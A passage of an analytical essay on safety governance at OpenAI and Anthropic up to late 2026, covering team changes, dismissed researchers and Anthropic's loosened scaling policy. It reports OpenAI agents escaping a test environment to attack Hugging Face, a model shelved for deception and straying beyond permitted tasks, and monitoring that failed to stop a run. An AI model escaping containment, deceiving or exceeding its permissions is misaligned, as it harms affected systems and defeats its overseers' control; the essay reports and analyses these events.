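| Tejal Patwardhan | 2020 Harvard graduate, first author of the biological study | Ran the team day to day | From July 2024 |
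| Sandhini Agarwal | Five years at OpenAI | Chair of the Safety Advisory Group | From about February 2025 |
| Johannes Heidecke | Joined OpenAI in 2021 as an AI safety analyst | Head of safety systems, including preparedness tests | 2024 to July 2026 |
| Dylan Scandinaro | AI safety team at Anthropic | Head of Preparedness | Appointed February 2026 |

Quiñonero Candela left to become what he called an intern on a team that uses AI in healthcare. A spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had spread the preparedness work across several teams and put Agarwal's group in charge of governance, including deciding which safeguards a model needed. OpenAI did not advertise for a new head until December 2025, when it offered a salary of up to $555,000. In the meantime it published the second framework, so neither the rules nor the work depended on having a head of preparedness.

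In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic, its closest competitor, as head of Preparedness. Tang's *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire* reported that Sam Altman announced the appointment on 3 February. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reported that Scandinaro had warned of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" from AI in a social media post. "Irrecoverable" is close to the definition of an existential risk, and nothing Madry said in his two 2023 statements went as far. Of the three heads of Preparedness, Scandinaro is therefore the most likely to have brought concern about existential risk into OpenAI. But such language is common at Anthropic, and one post can't show what he believed before he worked there. He also took over a framework that others had written, and OpenAI reorganised its safety staff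 within six months.

Heidecke held his post longer than any head of Preparedness held theirs. He was also responsible for training models to behave as intended, so he could connect the tests for dangerous abilities with the safeguards meant to contain them. Someone who joins as a safety analyst has probably thought about AI risk before, but we can't tell from the job title which risks.

He left in July 2026. OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), which relied on a report by Wired. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Stan noted that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. The arrangement can bring safety staff closer to models still in training, but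 it also makes their boss responsible for progress on those models.

### Disbanded or not?

On 17 August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. The team was disbanded only weeks after OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), an article based on the newspaper's report, says OpenAI described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

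OpenAI denied it the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin's publication, The Next Web. The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

Both sides say that different senior people at OpenAI are now responsible for biological and cyber work, and nobody appears to have lost a job. They disagree about whether specialists who share a boss still make up a team. In its reply, OpenAI named Jain but did not name a head of Preparedness.

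Giving each risk a separate owner may suit the work, since biological and hacking abilities need different tests. But a dangerous combination of abilities can go unnoticed when different people test for each one. According to the 2025 framework, a model skilled at hacking and able to act alone for long periods could get around the safeguards against every other risk. Someone has to look at all the results together, and under the framework that is the Safety Advisory Group's job. The framework's section on who makes decisions doesn't mention a Preparedness team, so OpenAI could break up the team without changing the rules.

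### The first critical warning

On the day OpenAI denied disbanding the team, it also announced preliminary evidence that Astra, a model still in development, met the critical threshold for hacking (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Critical is the most serious level in OpenAI's framework. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was to halt further development in this case until it had specified good enough safeguards and security.

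OpenAI did part of this. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also isolated its research systems more strictly from the internet and added monitoring that used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. But it continued some training of Astra under the new controls. OpenAI said it would revise the framework, but did not say that the controls met a defined critical standard.

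I think the framework had some effect here, though less than its wording implied. OpenAI lost time and money by pausing, and it gave the cyber threshold as one of its two reasons. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, which would have alarmed any company. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how long it would have paused for the threshold alone.

Laws now cover some of the same risks. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how the company meets new requirements in California and the European Union. The framework covers hacking, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, which resembles the persuasion risk that OpenAI had dropped a year earlier. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and went beyond what the law required.

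In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers a model from research to release, starting with keeping it contained while researchers work on it. Madry had introduced the team as a defence against bad people using AI, but by the end of 2026 OpenAI also had to defend itself and others against its own models.

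## What happened when safety-minded board members and staff opposed OpenAI's management?

A safety team's power is hard to judge while management agrees with it. OpenAI has had several open conflicts, each showing who objected, what they could do and who got their way. The departure of Anthropic's founders in 2020 was an early example, but the later conflicts are more informative because by then OpenAI had named safety teams and, from December 2023, written rules.

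| Episode | Who objected | What they could do | Outcome | Role of biology or hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman's removal, November 2023 | Four of six directors | Dismiss the chief executive | Altman returned within five days | None in the public reasons |
| Superalignment, 2023–24 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Ask for computing power OpenAI had promised | Both resigned and OpenAI closed the team | Very little |
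| Right-to-warn letter, June 2024 | 13 current and former AI company staff | Go public | No binding promise from OpenAI | None in the letter |
| AGI Readiness, October 2024 | Miles Brundage | Give advice | He resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team | None in the public reasons |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Safety staff | Report bad test results | OpenAI shelved the model | Indirect |
| Dismissals, October 2026 | Three safety researchers | Speak out and work with outside evaluators | OpenAI dismissed them | Two had investigated a hack by OpenAI's models |
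| Resignation, October 2026 | David Robinson | Quit and publish his reasons | OpenAI defended its approach | Hacking was a main example |

### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman as chief executive. They were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Sutskever, who was also the chief scientist. A nonprofit controlled the company, so the directors had a duty to the nonprofit's mission and not to investors. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and joined the board in 2021, the year Holden Karnofsky left it. Her seat formally gave her the kind of influence Open Philanthropy had hoped for when it gave OpenAI $30 million.

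The directors could dismiss the chief executive, but they had little power in practice because they couldn't make employees stay, and without its staff OpenAI would have had little left to govern. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Sutskever changed his mind and signed it too. Altman was back within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

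The directors wrote that they removed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days before Altman returned, wrote that they had not removed him over any specific disagreement about safety. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that the removal resulted from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

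The evidence that Altman's removal was about safety comes mainly from Toner. She said that he had not told the board about the release of ChatGPT and had given it inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes "on multiple occasions" (Lazzaro, 2024, *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*). Directors who are misinformed about such processes can't judge whether a release is safe. Three weeks before the removal, OpenAI (2023) described one such process, a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, which had to approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability and had reviewed GPT-4.

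Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, replied that in six months of near-daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues". But Toner was describing an earlier period, and after the crisis Altman had good reason to be careful with his directors.

Altman's alleged lack of candour is better supported than safety concerns as the reason for his dismissal. But some of what he allegedly misreported was about safety, so Toner's account fits both explanations. Her account does not support the claim that the directors had discovered a dangerous model.

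Nobody involved in the dispute gave biological weapons or cyberattacks as a reason for it. The directors most worried about severe risks lost, but less than four weeks after Altman's return, OpenAI still published its first Preparedness Framework, which included rules on biology and hacking.

### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI created the Superalignment team in July 2023 under Sutskever and Leike, and gave it four years to work on a future problem with training models on human feedback. This training stops working once a model is so much smarter than the people judging it that they can't tell a good answer from a bad one. The team planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one and use it to study how to align smarter systems.

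OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by June 2023. This amount was fixed, so the promise became easier to keep as the company acquired more chips. If OpenAI had 100 units that June, the team was due 20. Those 20 units would be only 4% of the total if the company grew to 500.

OpenAI didn't keep its promise to give Leike's team a share of its computing power over four years, according to reporting by Jeremy Kahn in Fortune that Lazzaro cites. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had not specified when in the four years the team would receive its share, so until it closed the team after less than a year, it could have argued that it still meant to deliver.

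Fortune (2024) reported in May that Leike had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point". Days after Sutskever announced his own departure, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Leike joined Anthropic later that month to do nearly the same job.

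In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that resignations had decimated the staff who worked on the safety of future, more general AI. Fortune (2024) named ten people who had left, including Sutskever, Leike and John Schulman, who joined Anthropic. Obsolete reported that Lilian Weng, who led safety at OpenAI, left that November.

Threatening to leave had worked for Altman's supporters because there were more than 700 of them and the business could not run without them, whereas ten safety researchers could leave without stopping any product.

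Superalignment had little to do with biological weapons or hackers, although Leike's list of subjects that deserved more effort included security and preparedness. OpenAI had presented Superalignment and Preparedness side by side in October 2023. Seven months later, it had disbanded Superalignment, whose two leaders feared what superintelligent AI might do. Preparedness, led by an engineer who wanted measurements, lost its leader that summer, but OpenAI kept its work going. One likely reason is that testing a finished model takes far less computing power than training new ones for alignment research. Another likely reason is that governments were asking for tests of biological and cyber abilities, while few were asking OpenAI to work out how to control superintelligence.

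### Warnings from inside in 2024

OpenAI could also stop departing staff from explaining why they had left. It had asked them to sign agreements not to disparage the company, and they risked losing their shares if they refused. In May 2024, after Vox reported this, OpenAI said it would not enforce the agreements.

On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to give up such agreements, tolerate open criticism, create an anonymous way to report risks to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and promise not to punish anyone who went public after other channels had failed. The dangers they listed ranged from inequality and misinformation to loss of control over AI systems and human extinction, but did not include biological weapons or cyberattacks.

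OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and welcomed debate, but did not accept the principles as binding. The signatories had more success with lawmakers. A 2025 California law protects some staff at frontier AI companies who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or managers. It probably doesn't protect staff who talk to a nonprofit evaluator, which became relevant in October 2026.

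A complaint that summer was more closely related to biology and hacking, because it concerned rushed tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic misuse. An anonymous employee told The Washington Post that OpenAI had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch", according to a Verge article that techyes copied. The new Preparedness Framework required the tests, but management still set the launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for staff.

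In October 2024 Brundage resigned and OpenAI disbanded his AGI Readiness team, which had advised the company on whether it and the world were prepared for AI as capable as people. He wrote that neither was ready. Obsolete called this further evidence that OpenAI was moving away from its original mission. His departure is weaker evidence than the end of Superalignment that safety staff lost a dispute with management, because he also gave personal reasons, including wanting to publish more freely and be more independent. He had worried about malicious hackers since at least 2018, but his role at OpenAI was only advisory.

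Brundage kept criticizing OpenAI after leaving it. *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI's account of its approach, defends iterative deployment, which means releasing each system, watching how people use and misuse it, and applying the lessons to the next. OpenAI argues that this also gives society time to adapt. Fortune (2025) reported that Brundage accused the company of rewriting its history and argued that the post puts the burden of proof on people who want to hold back a model, who would need overwhelming evidence of immediate danger.

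### A model OpenAI held back

By September 2026 both sides had stronger reasons to fight. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and over a thousand employees of leading AI companies had then signed a letter calling for slower development. But on 28 August OpenAI had started training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Fortune (2026).

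That month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model is honest and does what its operators want. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its permitted tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

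OpenAI gave up the release because of a bad result on alignment, the subject of the team it had closed two years earlier. This is the best evidence that safety staff at OpenAI could get their way. Anthropic had held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet for ten days in 2025, but released it when the results were acceptable.

Nothing suggests, however, that management wanted to release the model against Jain's advice, so the episode doesn't show who would have prevailed in a disagreement. A model that ignores its permissions is also a commercial risk, especially for a company that had just had to explain an attack by its own agents and was about to approach investors. Biology played no part in the decision. Hacking was indirectly relevant, because agents had exceeded their permissions in the Hugging Face incident.

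### Three researchers lose their jobs

Days later OpenAI fired three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly passed the information to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI confirmed on 1 October that it had parted ways with the three. It said its investigation had found that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

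The researchers were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that OpenAI had allowed to examine internal records of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had also helped investigate the attack. Wang had coined "pacing", the campaigners' word for slowing the most advanced AI until safety work catches up. All three had called for pacing or raised safety concerns on X in September.

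NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported the different reasons that Korbak, Balesni and Wang said OpenAI gave for firing them. Korbak said the company cited only the way he communicated with METR, and gave him no details and nothing in writing. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for reading an executive's email. She wrote that she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

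On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch and CNBC, they denied leaking a story to The Information about new model designs that are harder to monitor. Monitoring often means reading a model's written reasoning to catch a harmful plan before the model carries it out, which is harder when the design hides that reasoning. The three wrote that Balesni had been working on this problem with the support of board members and executives, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. They also wrote that the company was still drafting its policies on the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way.

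OpenAI said the next day that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust". It told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader praised their work and wrote that "we do not terminate employees for raising concerns". OpenAI did not tell TechCrunch which policies it meant. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) contains no further detail from the company.

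No one can check either account without the evidence OpenAI collected. An employer may have good reasons to keep the details of a dismissal private, and a sincere critic can still mishandle a document. But OpenAI had asked Korbak to talk to METR, and if the rules were changing as he worked, he could have broken one in good faith. The most useful comparison would be with staff who mishandled information in similar ways but had not criticised the company. If they kept their jobs, the three were probably right about the motive.

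The dismissals could affect safety work even if they were justified. Outside evaluators rely on employees to explain what the records mean and where to look, and employees who don't know which conversation led to Korbak's dismissal will probably talk to evaluators less.

OpenAI has not disclosed what information the three allegedly mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of it concerned biology or hacking. The only known link to hacking is Korbak and Balesni's work on the Hugging Face attack.

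### "The time for trial and error is over"

On 3 October, two days after the news of the dismissals, The Atlantic published an essay by David Robinson, who had just left OpenAI after three and a half years. Robinson had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He had previously been a visiting scientist at Cornell and taught at Apple's internal university. Nothing in that career suggests he came to OpenAI through effective altruism, so one of the main writers of its rules on biological and cyber risk probably didn't bring those priorities from that movement.

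He criticised iterative deployment. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI's defence of the method depends on people being able to survive a mistake and learn from it. That was a reasonable assumption for a chatbot that gave bad advice, but it is less reasonable for thousands of agents that can hack.

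Robinson's most worrying example came after the Hugging Face incident, when OpenAI tightened its security but the security soon failed again. *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, 华尔街见闻's Chinese version of the essay with commentary, says a monitoring system raised an alarm without stopping the model, and two and a half hours passed before someone shut down the training run by hand. Robinson imagined rogue agents holding a hospital's computers to ransom or disabling a power grid.

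He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection so that no single human error leads to a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). He had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying or reactors from melting down. He also wanted companies to hold off on building much stronger models until they knew how to make models behave safely when nobody is watching. Engineers understand how a reactor fails far better than anyone understands a large AI model, which limits the nuclear comparison, but his complaint about the missing experience doesn't depend on that comparison.

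Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) placed Robinson in a "growing chorus" of employees raising alarms. OpenAI told Reuters that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and it had recently done both. But Robinson accused the company of always sprinting towards the next launch, and OpenAI can cancel one launch without changing that. He concluded that the pressure for safety would have to come from outside.

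### Evaluators inside the company

OpenAI was already under some of that pressure. On 12 September Altman had promised to follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to keep this promise, and Balesni feared that the company would use their case as an excuse to cut off METR. In November 2026 OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside the company.

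An evaluator who can only question a finished model can miss what happened during training. Someone inside the company can compare its account with its records and ask staff about any differences. METR and Redwood had done this for Hugging Face, although they called their investigation "brief". The arrangement gives the researchers some of what they wanted, but it gives evaluators no power over a release and works much less well if employees are afraid to talk to them.

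Paul Christiano, whose work had shaped Anthropic's first scaling policy, thinks much as the critics do but now has more formal power. On 9 September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, which has the final say on safety decisions, according to 华尔街见闻. On joining he warned of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future, a warning Robinson quoted in his essay. The three researchers addressed their letter to Christiano's committee, among others. He can do more about such a complaint than Leike or Brundage could, but like Toner he depends on management and staff to tell him what is going on.

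## How much have Anthropic's founding priorities held under commercial pressure?

The people most worried about catastrophe had to persuade their managers at OpenAI, but at Anthropic they run the company. Dario Amodei has led it from the start, and his brother-in-law Holden Karnofsky led the latest rewrite of its safety policy. If Anthropic has drifted from its founding priorities, it isn't because its leader never shared them.

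Anthropic's founders made a commercial sacrifice before they had any customers. Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months, just before ChatGPT came out, because it was unsure how safe the model was and whether it wanted to start a race. OpenAI started the race anyway. No written policy required the delay, but Anthropic put its later promises in writing, so readers can check whether it kept them.

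### From a duty to pause to a freedom to pause

A commitment to pause was central to Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of Anthropic's own policy. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the whole policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but the company dropped the commitment nine months later.

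The table compares the first version with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026.

| Subject | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic pauses training or delays a release whenever its safeguards fall behind | Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing, and must delay in only two situations |
| Paying for a pause | Anthropic manages its finances so that it can afford one | No clause |
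| Competitors | Danger from their models does not excuse danger from Anthropic's | Danger from their models can help to justify going ahead |
| Catastrophe | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | The most severe harms, such as existential threats |
| Future safeguards | Anthropic defines the next safety level before training models at the current one | Anthropic recommends standards for the whole industry but does not promise to meet them alone |
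| Biological weapons | Strict safeguards for a model that substantially raises the risk | The same safeguards or better, whatever competitors do |
| Hacking | Experts must test a dangerous model for it before release | No threshold |
| Disclosure | Test results, where possible | A risk report every three to six months |

Anthropic made the biggest changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy in version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, but it had been loosening the policy since 2024. In October 2024, Anthropic itself reported two small lapses. It had finished a round of tests three days late, and it had not designed the tests in one field to provide the promised sixfold safety margin. It responded by relaxing both rules, extending the deadline from three months to six and replacing the margin with informal estimates.

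In the same revision, Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. Paul Christiano and ARC Evals had helped with the tests for that part of the policy. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define each safety level in advance.

On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could carry out such a theft, and that a would-be bioterrorist was more likely to use a jailbreak than a stolen model. This reasoning is plausible, but the timing makes it look as if Anthropic was fitting the standard to the security it already had.

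The timing of version 3.0 raises a similar doubt. Under the old rules, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of this threshold, but said that crossing it was increasingly difficult to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a much higher one. However, it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, even though the rules did not yet require one.

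One change, however, brought Anthropic's policy closer to what its founders feared most. In 2023, when they promised to stop development over catastrophic risks, the policy's definition of a catastrophe would have covered a very bad terrorist attack. The current definition gives existential threats as an example.

### When Anthropic must still delay

Both situations in which Anthropic must delay involve a "highly capable" model, which it defines by contribution to AI research. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automated research.

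Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding standard. If developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods in a year, they make a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would mean fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. In July 2026 Anthropic added that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. So if AI tools sped up research while a chip shortage slowed it by as much, the tools alone would not meet this part of the test, however much work they did.

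If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither rule applies in the most likely case, where Anthropic has no clear lead and only some of its competitors are careful. A model that could help a novice make a virus would not trigger either rule unless it was also exceptionally good at AI research. Anthropic has separately promised to keep its biological safeguards in place, but Williams and Freund point out that it is unclear whether the company would pause if it could not keep that promise.

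After readers questioned the new version, Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause in any circumstances it thought appropriate. Every company has that freedom, and the 2023 commitment was valuable because it limited Anthropic's discretion over when to pause.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic argued that no company could keep the world safe by pausing while others continued, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. It also thought some safeguards for future models might be impossible without a government's help. RAND, for example, had described a security standard strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers, and judged it "currently not possible".

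Anthropic's tests also proved less decisive than it had hoped. Claude passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but by the time such trials finished, more powerful models were available. In 2023 the company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act. Now it could not say with confidence when it had crossed one, and the American government was more interested in competitiveness.

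Anthropic could have kept the pause in its policy and defined the future safety levels so loosely that it would never need one, but it said it preferred to be open about the problem. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to a similar view. They thought the old policy had given Anthropic a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, since the declaration could force an expensive pause. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would break.

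They still worried about the effects of the change. They argued that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and could have pushed governments to act. A report admitting that the risk is too high would have less force if the company released the model anyway. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and some might use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken theirs. They also argued that if Anthropic believes only collective action will work, it should campaign harder for regulation.

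The collective-action problem is real but not new. ARC Evals described it in September 2023, the same month Anthropic made its promise. Anthropic acknowledges in its current policy that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and others rush ahead without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". It gave up the commitment before it was tested. By then a pause would have cost far more than in 2023, and the US government was less likely to respond to one. Those reasons are as much commercial and political as they are about safety, though someone sincerely worried about extinction could find them convincing, and Karnofsky apparently did.

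### Can the Long-Term Benefit Trust hold the founders to their mission?

Anthropic's founders created the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a check on the company and themselves. Its trustees own no shares in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The Trust holds a special class of share that pays nothing, but it lets the Trust elect and remove most of the company's directors.

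| Trustee | Appointed | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | 2023 | Founder of the Alignment Research Center |
| Jason Matheny | 2023 | Head of RAND |
| Neil Buddy Shah | 2023 | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, formerly at GiveWell |
| Kanika Bahl | 2023 | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity |
| Zach Robinson | 2023 | Head of Effective Ventures US, which housed several EA organisations |
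| Richard Fontaine | 2025 | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January 2026 | Former justice of the California Supreme Court, head of the Carnegie Endowment |
| Ben Bernanke | July 2026 | Former chair of the Federal Reserve |

The first trustees came largely from the founders' world of effective altruism, global health and AI safety. Matheny and Christiano, who knew most about catastrophic risk, left within eight months. The later trustees are better known in Washington. Anthropic stressed Cuéllar's experience in law, governance and international affairs when it announced his appointment (Anthropic, 2026), and introduced Bernanke as an economist who had steered the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis (Anthropic, 2026). Cuéllar has a loose link to the older network through Carnegie, where Karnofsky had been a visiting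 scholar. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

The best-documented use of the Trust's power is its choice of directors. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), three of its choices were on the board by October 2026: Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former Microsoft finance chief Chris Liddell. None of them made a career in AI safety. The Trust was entitled to a fourth director, but that seat was vacant. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and an investors' representative. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, had the casting vote in a tie, so the Trust's directors could not outvote the other three until the Trust filled its fourth seat.

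The Trust has more say over individual models than it used to. In 2023 Anthropic had to consult it only before changing the policy, and the board could make the change even if the trustees disagreed. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve or reject the reviewers. Anthropic also needs the Trust's approval for a report if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. This is the closest the Trust comes to having a veto on a model. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide.

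Anthropic (2026) plans to publish a Public Benefit Report every year, and the 2026 edition ends with a commentary from the Trust. In the report, Anthropic measures itself against five goals. The first two are that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved" and that safety becomes a universal practice backed by law. A trustee who thinks the company is failing could say so publicly, which may embarrass Anthropic but can't stop it.

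The founders kept a good deal of power when they sold shares to the public. Anthropic said in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies file before a listing, that its seven founders would jointly control 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Employees got a class of shares with votes on a few matters. Mowshowitz reads this to mean that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. So the Trust can't fully protect the company's mission from the founders, though the founders can protect it from other shareholders. It is also hard to tell how secure the Trust is, because Anthropic has not published the agreement that governs it.

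### Two lists from October 2026

About a week before the filing became news, critics and defenders were arguing about Anthropic's record. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate known for investigating AI companies, listed nine things that made him ask what Anthropic really was. Amodei replied with a list of things from the past year that had helped safety and cost the company money. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises both lists. Items in the same row of the table are not replies to each other.

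| Calvin's list | Amodei's list |
|---|---|
| An in-house team to design chips | Support for SB 53, California's AI safety law |
| Deals for $500 billion of computing power | Strict filters on biology |
| Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks | The delay of Mythos |
| Heavy spending on speeding up AI research | An essay calling for stronger AI laws |
| No more one-sided promise to slow down or stop | The clash with the Pentagon |
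| A weaker compliance framework alongside the main policy | Support for controls on chip exports |
| A letter to Congress, later walked back, that blamed hacking by Claude on a misconfiguration | Refusal to sell to companies based in China |
| The remark that "you can't do safety from second place" | Detailed reports on its models |
| A draft bill that would override many state laws | 5% of its shares for a public benefit fund |

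Amodei called Calvin's first four items ordinary business. He defended the changes to the policy and the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility, and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the last three better. His general defence was the "race to the top", in which a frontier company shows that it can build AI responsibly and its competitors have to follow.

Calvin's figure for computing power was, if anything, too low, since Mowshowitz put the commitments in Anthropic's filing at roughly $800 billion. Calvin was also right about the promise to pause, but his summary omits the biological safeguards, which Anthropic still promises to maintain regardless of what others do.

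Amodei's claim about biology holds up fairly well. Anthropic's current policy requires filters at least as robust as the first ones it used under ASL-3, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around them. Filters that block too much annoy paying scientists, so they have a commercial cost. But Anthropic had left these filters off for its contractors for months, so its practice hasn't always been as strict as its rules.

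Holding Mythos back in April 2026 must have cost Anthropic sales, but releasing a model so good at finding software flaws could have cost it more. Mowshowitz doubts that any item on the list was a scheme, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did in several cases.

The essay is evidence of what Amodei wants, although publishing it required little of him. He wrote that Mythos had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and that biological risks might soon follow. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted mandatory testing for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and for models that automate research. The draft bill that leaked in the autumn fits badly with this record because it would override so much state law, and Amodei's first item was a state law. For the same reason, Mowshowitz thought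 the bill not clearly better than passing nothing, though he considered it stronger than a rival bill in some respects and weaker in others.

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to agree that the government could use Claude for any lawful purpose, because that would include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic accepted a serious loss for a principle, but that principle was unrelated to engineered pandemics or slowing down AI development.

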